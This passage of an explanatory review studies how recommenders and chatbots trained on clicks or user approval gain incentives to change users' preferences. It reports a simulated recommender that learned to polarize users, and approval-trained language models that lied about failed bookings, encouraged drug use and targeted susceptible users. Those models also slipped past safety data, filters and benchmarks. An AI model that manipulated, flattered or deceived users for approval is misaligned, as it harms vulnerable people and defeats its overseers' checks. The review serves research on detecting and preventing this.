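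r̄(π, s′, θ_influenced) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_natural) > ε

for a positive ε, where the maximum covers all policies π₀ that never influence the person, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In other words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, every best policy will eventually involve changing them.

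The proof works because the system loses only a limited number of points by influencing the person, while the benefit keeps growing. Suppose the system needs k steps to change the person and loses C points during them, compared with its best alternative. If it then gains δ points per step over that alternative, influence earns more points in total once the number of steps, H, exceeds k + C/δ. For Bob, k is 1, C is 110 and δ is 90, so the threshold is about 2.2 steps.

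The theorem's conditions are sufficient for an influence incentive but not necessary. Real people don't meet them, because they have more than two preference states, change partly by chance, and can often change back. Even Bob doesn't meet them, because doing nothing returns him to θ_natural. Converting him still earns the system more reward, since it can keep him converted with content he now enjoys.

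The most important premise is that the changed person yields more reward. If Bob the believer scored everything at −100, converting him would never increase the system's reward. The premise is plausible for a recommender if people's tastes follow biased assimilation, because repeated exposure then pushes ratings toward the maximum.

### Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

These calculations require reward values that a designer rarely has, but a causal influence diagram can reveal a potential incentive without them. The diagram is a graph with squares for decisions, circles for chance variables and diamonds for utilities. A solid arrow from X to Y means that Y depends on X, and a dashed arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. If a path runs from one of the agent's decisions through a variable to a utility, the agent can have an instrumental control incentive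 on that variable, meaning that it might control the variable to earn reward.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) draws such a diagram for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. The system's record of a user consists mostly of recent clicks, which do not fully reveal the user's preferences. For example, two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photos. Their records are identical, but they will probably respond differently to an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a separate variable for preferences, even though the system never observes it.

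With this variable included, a recommendation can lead to reward along two kinds of path:

- recommendation → click → reward
- recommendation → later preferences → later click → later reward

Designers want the system to earn clicks directly, by recommending things the user already likes. But recommendations can also change what the user later wants, and so affect later clicks. Because of this second path, the system may have an instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences, meaning that it could get more clicks by changing them. The diagram alone doesn't show whether changing preferences would increase clicks, because that depends on the size and direction of the effects.

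Kasirzadeh and Evans call this kind of influence "user tampering" and define it in two stages. User tampering is learnable if the system can affect the user's preferences and would increase its expected reward by doing so. The system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Because training involves chance, two runs could differ for unrelated reasons, so a careful test of exploitation would compare many runs with and without this effect.

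An influence incentive, as Carroll and colleagues define it, can exist without any exploitation. For the viewer who starts out liking cooking a little more than politics, a system that can show only pure cooking or pure politics earns the most by always showing cooking, whether or not tastes can change. Doing so involves no exploitation, but under biased assimilation it turns the viewer's tastes entirely toward cooking, which would not have happened if the system had shown nothing. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that includes such side effects.

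### Why this is not tampering with the reward function

A recommender's reward function stays the same throughout, giving 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The user's preferences affect how likely a click is, so changing them alters the transition probabilities. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore reject the description of the user as the reward function, even though the user's reactions determine the reward. In reward-function tampering, by contrast, an agent alters the rule that turns outcomes into scores, for instance by shifting its own estimate of what its designers want.

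This does not conflict with the DR-MDP, because the reward function that changes there is Bob's, while the recommender's own only counts his clicks.

The classification affects which remedies can work. Several proposed remedies for reward-function tampering require that the hidden quantity not affect the next state the agent observes. A recommender cannot meet this requirement because it learns from clicks, which depend on the user's preferences. Another remedy, scoring recommendations with a separate model of the user's preferences, might work for recommenders, but it requires an account of how those preferences would have developed without the recommender.

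### A recommender that learned to polarize its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard algorithm would discover user tampering. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. It earns 1 point per click. Five types of user start with different probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
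|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-leaning user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the probability at 0.75. Right-leaning users respond to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists do not polarize.

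Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong-left user's probability of clicking a left-wing article by exactly 10 percent. If the system shows only left-wing articles, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12. If it starts with seven right-wing articles, the probability rises from 0.4 to the ceiling of 0.75, and the expected number of clicks is (7 × 0.1) + (23 × 0.75) = 17.95. In a session of eight recommendations or fewer, this tampering would produce fewer expected clicks than showing only left-wing articles.

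The researchers trained the recommender by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and updates those estimates with experience. They used a version without neural networks because it provably converges toward the optimal policy. The neural-network version common in industry might have learned a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward. The recommender's only information about a user was how many articles it had shown from each source and how many clicks each source had received.

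After training, the researchers ran 10,000 sessions with each type of user. With left-leaning users, the recommender behaved differently in three phases:

1. **Profile.** In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles, and the user's responses revealed their leaning.
2. **Polarize.** In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them.
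3. **Satisfy.** In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which by then attracted more clicks.

With right-leaning users, it did the reverse. With centrists, whom it could not polarize, it mostly recommended what they already liked. The three phases also appeared with four types of user that were not included in the training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans infer exploitation from this pattern, but they do not report training a second recommender on users with fixed preferences, the comparison their definition calls for. Still, the second phase is hard to explain otherwise, because the recommender had already identified the user's leaning and was getting fewer clicks than it could have. The centrist exception also suggests that the recommender had not simply learned to show polarizing content to everyone.

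A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that policies without deliberate tampering can do about as well, yet their algorithm learned to tamper each time they retrained it. But the simple policy also polarizes people by accident, because its ten random recommendations show a left-leaning user more than three right-wing articles on average. Some of the later clicks it earns therefore come from preferences it has changed.

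The simulated users polarize by design, so the experiment shows that an algorithm can find and use such an effect, but not that the effect exists in people. The design is based on a field study in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, but large field experiments disagree about the direction of the effect. If the simulated users instead followed the mere-exposure rule, right-wing articles would not make a left-leaning user click on more left-wing ones. The system could increase clicks just by showing more of what the user already preferred, and it would be hard to distinguish from a recommender that doesn't plan to change users' preferences.

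### Would a shorter horizon remove the incentive?

Because long horizons make influence more profitable, an obvious remedy is to make the system short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues identify three ways in which the horizon matters:

- **What the system can do.** A system with a horizon shorter than N steps cannot carry out, or discover in training, a form of influence that takes N steps.
- **Whether the benefits arrive in time.** Influence often costs reward at first. A short horizon can end before the gains make up for the loss, as it does for Bob at horizons of one and two.
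- **Whether the costs arrive in time.** Influence can also bring reward now and losses later, and a short horizon hides the losses.

The first two effects favor short horizons, but the third favors long ones. The researchers illustrate it with clickbait, which attracts attention at once but erodes the reader's trust. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a trusting reader scores an ordinary news story at 5 and clickbait at 8, but scores everything at 1 after seeing any clickbait. A system with a horizon of one step shows clickbait immediately. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait gives a total of 17, while showing ten news stories gives 50.

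The best ten-step plan is nine news stories followed by clickbait, which earns 53, because the loss of trust comes after the plan ends. But many systems make a new plan after every step. A system that always looks two steps ahead would never show clickbait, because at each step it would plan to show it at the next one.

Carroll and colleagues say YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could remove clickbait but reward another strategy, such as encouraging addictive use.

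The incentive can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In another of the paper's examples, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of its first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the per-step reward eventually falling below zero. Influence is impossible at a horizon of one step. Inaction scores higher at horizons of two to five steps, influence scores higher from six to fifteen, and inaction scores higher again from sixteen onward. A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive and might wrongly conclude that 10 was safe.

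With a one-step horizon, later rewards do not count, so the causal diagram has no path from a recommendation through later preferences to a reward. The system therefore has no instrumental control incentive on preferences. It may still change them as a side effect, as the clickbait example shows.

### Training that brings back the long view

Even a one-step objective may not produce a short-sighted system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that improve their results by changing the data they will later face. It calls an incentive "hidden" if the system ignores it, and "revealed" if the system can learn to act on it during training. According to the paper, the choice of training algorithm can reveal an incentive even if the objective stays the same.

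They test for this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should therefore always defect. Cooperating, like converting Bob, means accepting a loss now for a larger gain later.

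Agents trained by an ordinary algorithm to maximize only the current reward almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. With this addition, many agents cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. One likely reason is that selection operates over a longer period than the individual agents do. An agent that tends to cooperate gets into better situations, so it can score higher when the algorithm compares results.

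In a second test, a model only had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for both was zero. However, a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Ordinary training produced guesses near zero, while population-based training often produced the higher guess. A system that only makes predictions can therefore learn to give up accuracy now to make later predictions easier.

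Q-learning sometimes failed the prisoner's dilemma test without any selection between agents. In 10 of 30 runs, an agent with a discount factor of zero learned to cooperate most of the time. Such an agent tends to repeat its moves, so it usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its estimates can therefore credit cooperation with the benefits of the previous move. The researchers started these runs by setting the previous move to cooperation and giving the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this start, the agents always learned to defect.

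Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learned to predict which type of article a user would click on. Seeing an article increased the user's interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted further, and the mix of users changed faster. Interests drifted under ordinary training too, because the researchers had built this effect into the simulation. At equal accuracy, population-based training produced more drift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above about 60 percent. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could take advantage of the effect.

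This simulation also distinguishes between changing what individual users like and driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Either can make users easier to predict, so average engagement may rise even if nobody's preferences have changed.

### Feedback loops without any planning

A recommender can shift preferences even if neither its objective nor its training rewards long-term results. Suppose a system always shows the item with the highest predicted rating, without planning for later items, and its engineers regularly retrain it on new data. The viewer at (0.6, 0.8) gets a cooking video. Under biased assimilation with a step size of 0.5, this raises their rating of cooking from 0.80 to 0.89 and lowers their rating of politics from 0.60 to 0.45. The new data strengthen the system's prediction that the viewer likes cooking, so it shows more cooking videos. Each one moves the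 viewer's preferences further toward cooking, which makes the next prediction more accurate.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger simulation to study how repeated retraining affects purchases. It starts from the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people and simulates two more years of shopping, with monthly retraining. It compares several common recommendation algorithms, none of which plan ahead, and varies how often shoppers choose from the recommended items rather than on their own.

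As shoppers relied more on recommendations, they spread their purchases more evenly across the kinds of product they bought, but under most algorithms total sales became more concentrated on a few popular products. Whether shoppers' purchases became more alike depended on the algorithm. With LightGCN, which makes recommendations from a network of users and items, the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases rose by as much as 110 percent. With NeuMF, a neural network that was the most accurate predictor in the comparison, the overlap fell by up to 33 percent.

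These results concern purchases, which can change without any change in taste. The simulated shoppers' own choices depend on what is popular and what they have bought before, so recommendations affect them by changing sales figures and purchase histories. The 110 percent increase occurred as the simulation approached the extreme case in which shoppers bought only recommended items and their purchases mainly reflected what the algorithm offered. The simulation therefore shows that retraining can make behavior more uniform, but not that people come to want the same things.

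### Has this happened in deployed recommenders?

Companies have deployed recommenders that learn from long-term rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a Facebook system that decides whether to send or drop each notification. It replaced a system that scored each notification separately, and it increased activity and what the company calls meaningful interactions. The engineers chose reinforcement learning because much of a notification's value arrives long after the decision to send it. They also included a penalty for sending, to limit the number of notifications.

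The increase in activity does not show that users' preferences changed. Better-timed notifications could bring people back more often without changing what they want. People who receive fewer irrelevant notifications may also be less likely to ignore the rest.

YouTube used reinforcement learning in one of the systems that propose videos for a user's page, while a separate model ranked the proposals. The learning rule credits each recommendation with both the immediate and later rewards that follow it. According to Rawat, adapting this rule to choose a set of videos instead of a single video increased viewing time by 0.85 percent over the previous version. Another change, which corrected for the system learning from choices made by older recommenders, nearly tripled how often it proposed videos from outside the historically most popular ranks.

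Neither result isolates the value of planning ahead. Both studies compare versions of the learning rule that differ in how they handle past data or sets of videos, so the gains could come from better selection for users whose tastes stay the same. Rawat notes that the YouTube study did not test whether the gains came from effects over time or measure how preferences formed. No one has traced a gain in engagement to changed preferences in either deployment, although these studies were not designed to detect such a link.

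A platform could test whether a recommender gains engagement by changing what users want. It could randomly assign some users to a long-horizon recommender and others to a one-step version, then give both groups the same recommendations for a while. If their choices still differed, the long-horizon system would probably have changed something about the users or the accounts they follow. The platform would then need to check whether the users whose preferences had changed most also accounted for the extra engagement.

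## Do language models trained on user approval learn to steer their users?

A chatbot has more ways to influence a user than a recommender does, because it writes its own replies and can fit them to whatever the user has just told it, while a recommender chooses among items that other people have made. Many chatbots let users rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which gives companies free data on what users like. Training on these ratings can make a chatbot more useful. But users may also give a thumbs up because a reply contains a comforting falsehood, or because the chatbot has changed what they want.

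*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early controlled test of what a language model learns from user ratings when some users reward harmful replies.

### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. They then repeated four steps until the ratings stopped rising:

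1. The model talks with simulated users, each of whom starts from a different prompt.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. A training step makes replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely, and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely.

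The last step uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because users generally rate single replies instead of comparing two replies to the same message.

The simulated users brought four kinds of request:

| Setting | What the user brings | Topics | Starting prompts | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
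| Therapy-talk | A problem such as gambling, drinking or anger | 12 | 76,800 | 1 |
| Action-advice | Doubts about whether to do something harmful | 8 | 25,600 | 2 |
| Booking-assistance | A request for a booking, which then fails | 4 | 12,800 | 2 |
| Political-questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | 4 | 12,800 | 1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote the 128,000 prompts for these 28 sub-environments.

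Before this training, the model had almost no problems, apart from some action-advice conversations and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In the most dangerous therapy-talk topics, the rate of harmful replies to users who wanted approval rose to 100 percent, according to a language model acting as judge. For example, the trained model told a chef who had survived an overdose that a little heroin would help him through an important night. It told another user that it had reserved a restaurant table, although the booking system had returned an error.

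### Which conversations could change a preference?

Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming", but the models raised their ratings in different ways. In booking-assistance, the user wants a table and can't see the error message. The model earns a good rating by saying that the booking succeeded, and the user would presumably retract that rating on arriving at the restaurant. The user now has a false belief but still wants the same thing. This is gaming in a narrow sense, because the rating depends on the user not knowing that the booking failed.

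In political-questions, the model flatters a preference that the user already has. The rating model's instructions give the user a fixed ideology and a preference for replies that match it. The conversation ends after one reply, so making the user more extreme could not benefit the model later. In therapy-talk, the model also appeals to an existing preference. In the overspending topic, for instance, some users "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", according to the instructions. Many of these users also want to stop, like Alice when she asked her assistant to refuse her fast food. The model gets its rating by supporting their wish to overspend over their wish to stop.

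Changing a user's preferences would mean changing how they evaluate the same outcomes. Action-advice comes closest to this. In one example, a transplant recipient is unsure whether to skip a dose of anti-rejection medication. After the model's first reply, another language model estimates how likely the user now is to skip the dose, and the simulation samples the user's decision from this estimate. A user who takes the harmful action enjoys it and then rates the next reply in a good mood. Training treats every reply in a top-rated conversation as a good example, so the first reply gets credit for ratings given after the user has acted.

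Suppose users rate a cautious first reply 6, abstain, and then rate the second reply 6 as well. They rate an encouraging first reply only 5, but 80 percent of them then act and rate the second reply 9, while the others rate it 6. The two ratings total 12 after a cautious first reply and an average of 5 + (0.8 × 9) + (0.2 × 6) = 13.4 after an encouraging one. As with converting Bob, the system loses a little now and gains more later. If only the first rating counted, the system would do better to urge caution.

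Action-advice therefore has a changing θ in the broad sense, which includes moods. But the simulation doesn't test whether the transplant patient now cares less about keeping the organ, or would want the same advice next week. It is also designed to make the harmful action pleasant regardless of what the model has said about it. The result shows that approval training can teach a model to talk people into harmful actions, which is serious, but it doesn't show that the model changes their lasting preferences.

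Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction when they reject the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests a deeper and more lasting effect, such as a change in values. They find it more natural to say that their model exploits flaws in how users give feedback, though they note that the mathematics is consistent with either description.

Slow changes in preference would require longer conversations. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, though the experiment does not show whether they would.

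### Singling out susceptible users

Only some people who tell a chatbot about a gambling problem want encouragement to gamble, so the researchers divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" users, who reward approval of their harmful plans, and others, who reward advice against them. Each user had a short profile like one a chatbot might keep in its memory. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

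Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to give harmful replies to them and appropriate ones to nearly everyone else. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. Their profiles differ only in the character traits listed. The model praises the independent Mateo for admitting the harm he causes and offers to explore the reasons for it. It tells the dependent Mateo that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

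In further experiments, half of the users were gameable and the cues were different:

- When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use the color, and did so faster than it had learned from signs of gullibility.
- When the only cues were subtle differences in the opening message, the model struggled to tell users apart after one turn, but managed easily with two.
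- When the opening messages were identical, the model had to rely on how users responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with others.

The color result suggests that the model doesn't need to recognize weakness in users. Gullibility doesn't affect how these users rate replies, because the instructions specify which answer each group likes. The model learns from the profile which answer to give, and it flatters the users who want approval. The experiment doesn't test whether gullible people are easier to change.

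The model needs a stronger cue when gameable users are rarer. Suppose encouragement earns a 9 from gameable users and a 2 from others, while cautious advice earns a 4 from gameable users and an 8 from others. Encouragement has the higher expected rating only if the user has more than a 6/11 chance, or about 55 percent, of being gameable. If half of all users are gameable, a weak hint is enough. If 2 percent are, the hint must be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among others. A profile stating that someone believes the chatbot is infallible may be that informative, but an ordinary message may not be. In the experiments with subtle cues, half the users were always gameable, so the results don't show that a model could identify a 2 percent minority without such a profile.

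Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) word the finding more cautiously in the conference version of their paper. They write that training "can" teach a model to target a small minority of users, and that the incentive to do so depends partly on how easy these users are to identify.

### Safety training and filters

The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. It did, however, improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, where lower is better:

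| Model | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on user ratings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2 percent gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with added safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

A developer who looked only at these scores would choose the model with the added safety examples, although it still encouraged harmful behavior in therapy-talk. The model that targeted 2 percent of users looks no worse than the original because general tests don't contain the profiles that trigger its harmful replies.

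Filtering the training data worked somewhat better. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations in which it judged that the model had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried filters based on a simple instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, as well as one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best.

They failed for different reasons. In the booking-assistance and action-advice settings, the judge often missed subtle steering. In the therapy-talk and political-questions settings, it removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. Perhaps slightly more indulgent replies still earned higher ratings, and the model extrapolated to even more indulgent ones.

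After filtering, the model also stopped falsely claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to discourage users from booking at all. One user wanted a pass to a film festival but wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. The model agreed that it could be and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the search had failed. Carroll (2024), in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, compares the process to "whack a mole" because the incentive to manipulate remains after a filter removes one form of manipulation.

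Reading the model's reasoning was of limited help. When the researchers told the trained model to write out its reasons before replying, it occasionally wrote that it was exploiting a user's dependence, but more often it wrote that the harmful advice was good for the user. According to the profile in one extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and only 1 of 20 replies advised against taking it.

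### How much depends on the simulation?

The most obvious objection is that no real person rated the replies. The researchers wrote the rules that made harmful replies popular, and they concede that some settings are unrealistic, since real booking systems do not always fail and harmful actions are not always enjoyable. They respond that a few users who reward harmful replies are enough to cause the problem. Some people do prefer validation to criticism, or rate a reply before its consequences appear, and users can't penalize errors they can't see. This defense is strongest for booking-assistance, where hidden information affects every user. For therapy-talk, it also depends on the model identifying the minority who reward harmful replies, which the researchers' profiles made easier than it might be in practice.

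They also point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human evaluators' ratings taught models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. They argue that evaluators should be harder to exploit than users because the model usually knows nothing about them individually. The study supports the claim that real ratings can reward deception, but it concerns correctness rather than preferences.

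Another objection is that results from an 8-billion-parameter model may not hold for larger ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behavior rose in those too. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Llama, but these experiments don't show how models far larger than these, with stronger safety training, would behave.

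### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed this behavior to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI published a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Training had combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favor agreeable replies.

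Approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update based on the users' reactions. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version.

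This is evidence from a deployed system that rewarding approval can contribute to flattery, as it did in the simulations. It doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It also doesn't show that the model targeted anyone. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's account doesn't measure what users wanted before and after the update, so it can't show whether their preferences changed.

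OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people later regret following a flattering reply. But, as with recommenders, a longer horizon could also reward the system for changing what its users want.

Williams and colleagues also observe that, as of 2024, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They suggest that such training could have contributed to one case. The pattern could also arise because these platforms attract more vulnerable users or have weaker safety training.

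### Later training studies

Later experiments have tested other forms of approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and the models learned from the majority's choice. In one training method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

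Competing for approval increased misconduct in 18 of 20 comparisons across two models, two training methods and five measures. With the second method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, while Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama before and after training. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, which shows that training on simulated approval can increase approval from real people. Deception probably explains little of the gain, because misrepresentation rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 percent of pitches. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won, those pitches would account for only about a third of a percentage point of the 6.2-point advantage over an even split. Each message stood alone, so the models could not gain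 approval by changing someone's taste for later messages.

Training over several turns would give a model the opportunity to learn to steer its users. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from logs of real conversations. At every turn, the simulated user generates private thoughts, reactions and a rating of the assistant. Using these ratings as rewards in multi-turn training worked as well as using a separate judge model, with less than half the computation.

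Such simulators could replace the hand-written users in an experiment like Williams and colleagues'. To test whether preferences changed, a researcher would have each simulated user rank the same outcomes before and after a conversation, then compare the shift with the one caused by an assistant not trained on approval. The result would still depend on how accurately the simulator reproduced changes in people's preferences. Conversation logs may contain little about what people wanted a month after the conversation.

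## Can preference shifts be predicted and penalized before a recommender is deployed?

If a new recommender changes what people want, a trial on real users will reveal this only after some users' preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose using records that platforms already keep to predict these changes before deployment. Designers could then reject a policy that shifts preferences too far, or penalize such shifts during training.

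### Inferring preferences from choices

A platform's records contain the slates it showed (lists of recommended items) and the item each user picked. They do not contain preferences, so Carroll and colleagues infer these through a choice model. They use the conditional logit model, in which the probability that a user picks an item of type x is proportional to

(share of x in the slate) × exp(β p·x)

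As before, p·x is the user's rating of the item, and β sets how consistently they pick what they rate highly. Suppose the viewer at (0.6, 0.8) gets a slate with equal amounts of politics and cooking. They pick cooking 55 percent of the time if β is 1 and 69 percent of the time if β is 4.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over their preferences at the next step. The choice model converts this into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network so that the choices users actually made become more probable under the model. The network can therefore learn how preferences respond to slates without anyone specifying a rule such as biased assimilation. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a thesis on the mathematics of recommenders,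 contrasts this approach with borrowing a rule from psychology or from research on how opinions spread.

The designer still has to supply the choice model. Without it, the network would have to infer both how preferences change and how they lead to choices from the same choice data, which Carroll and colleagues consider too difficult without some other assumption. Even with a choice model, different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict the same choices.

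### Trying a policy on simulated users

To predict the effect of a new policy, the method runs the network forward:

1. The network estimates the user's preferences from their history.
2. The new policy selects a slate.
3. The simulation draws a choice from the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history, and repeats the process.

The average over many runs is the predicted path of the user's preferences. The prediction is more reliable if the platform has used many different policies in the past, because the new policy may produce histories unlike any in the records.

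The existing recommender has already influenced the users in the records. To estimate how their preferences would have developed under another policy from the start, a second network infers their initial preferences from their later behavior, and a third simulates how those preferences would change under the other policy. This method loses some information because it recovers only users' initial preferences, not the rest of their state of mind, such as what they expected to see next.

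### Measuring and penalizing a shift

Carroll and colleagues name two candidate "safe shifts" that they somewhat trust and flag large departures from these for investigation, rather than trying to define harmful shifts. The first candidate is no shift at all, which makes the user's initial preferences the baseline. The second is how preferences would have developed under random recommendations, which they call "natural preference shifts".

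They measure the departure by rating every item the user picks under policy π in two ways:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·pₜ − xₜ·pₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here pₜ is the user's preference vector under π and pₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the baseline. For instance, if the viewer initially rated political videos at 0.60 and now rates them at 0.93, each one they pick adds 0.33 to the departure from their initial preferences.

The penalized objective is total engagement minus ν₁ times the departure from initial preferences and ν₂ times the departure from preferences under random recommendations. Substituting the formula for D gives, for each step,

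(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)(xₜ·pₜ) + ν₁(xₜ·p₀) + ν₂(xₜ·pₜʳᵃⁿᵈ)

The experiments give the three ratings equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. The system therefore favors content that the user likes now, would have liked at the start, and would have liked after a period of random recommendations. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds the departure, whereas the text subtracts it.

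The same idea protects Bob from the conspiracy content. If doing nothing replaces random recommendations, both baselines are the unconverted Bob's preferences. Over ten steps, converting him scores 800 by his current preferences at each step and −1,000 by each baseline, for a total of −1,200. Leaving him alone scores 100 by all three measures, for a total of 300. But the numbers are the same for Diana, so the penalty also stops the trainer from getting her off the couch.

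D can be negative, and it can be zero when preferences have changed, even though Carroll and colleagues call it a distance. Suppose the viewer's preferences move from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), reversing their ranking of politics and cooking, while the system shows only videos that mix the two equally. The viewer rates these videos at 0.99 before and after the shift, so D is zero. D detects a shift only if the shift changes how the user rates what they picked.

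### The simulated test

Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues used simulated users. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, and a user's rating of an item was the cosine of the angle between the two. The users' preferences started near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°, and changed according to the chosen-preferences model described earlier.

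β also varied with the user's preferences, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. Near a peak, users more reliably pick what they like, so they produce more engagement. A system that plans ahead can increase engagement by moving users to 270°, but a user who starts at 130° and ends there would rate their original favorite content at −0.77.

The network was trained on 7,500 histories of ten steps each and tested on another 2,500. On the test histories, it estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of preference change. It also predicted fairly accurately how the whole group would develop under random recommendations.

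The researchers then trained recommenders directly on the simulated users, with access to their true preferences. Some used reinforcement learning (RL) to plan ahead, and others were myopic, meaning that they considered only the current step. The table shows total ratings of the items users picked:

| Preferences used for rating | Myopic, no penalty | RL, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | RL, penalty |
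|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
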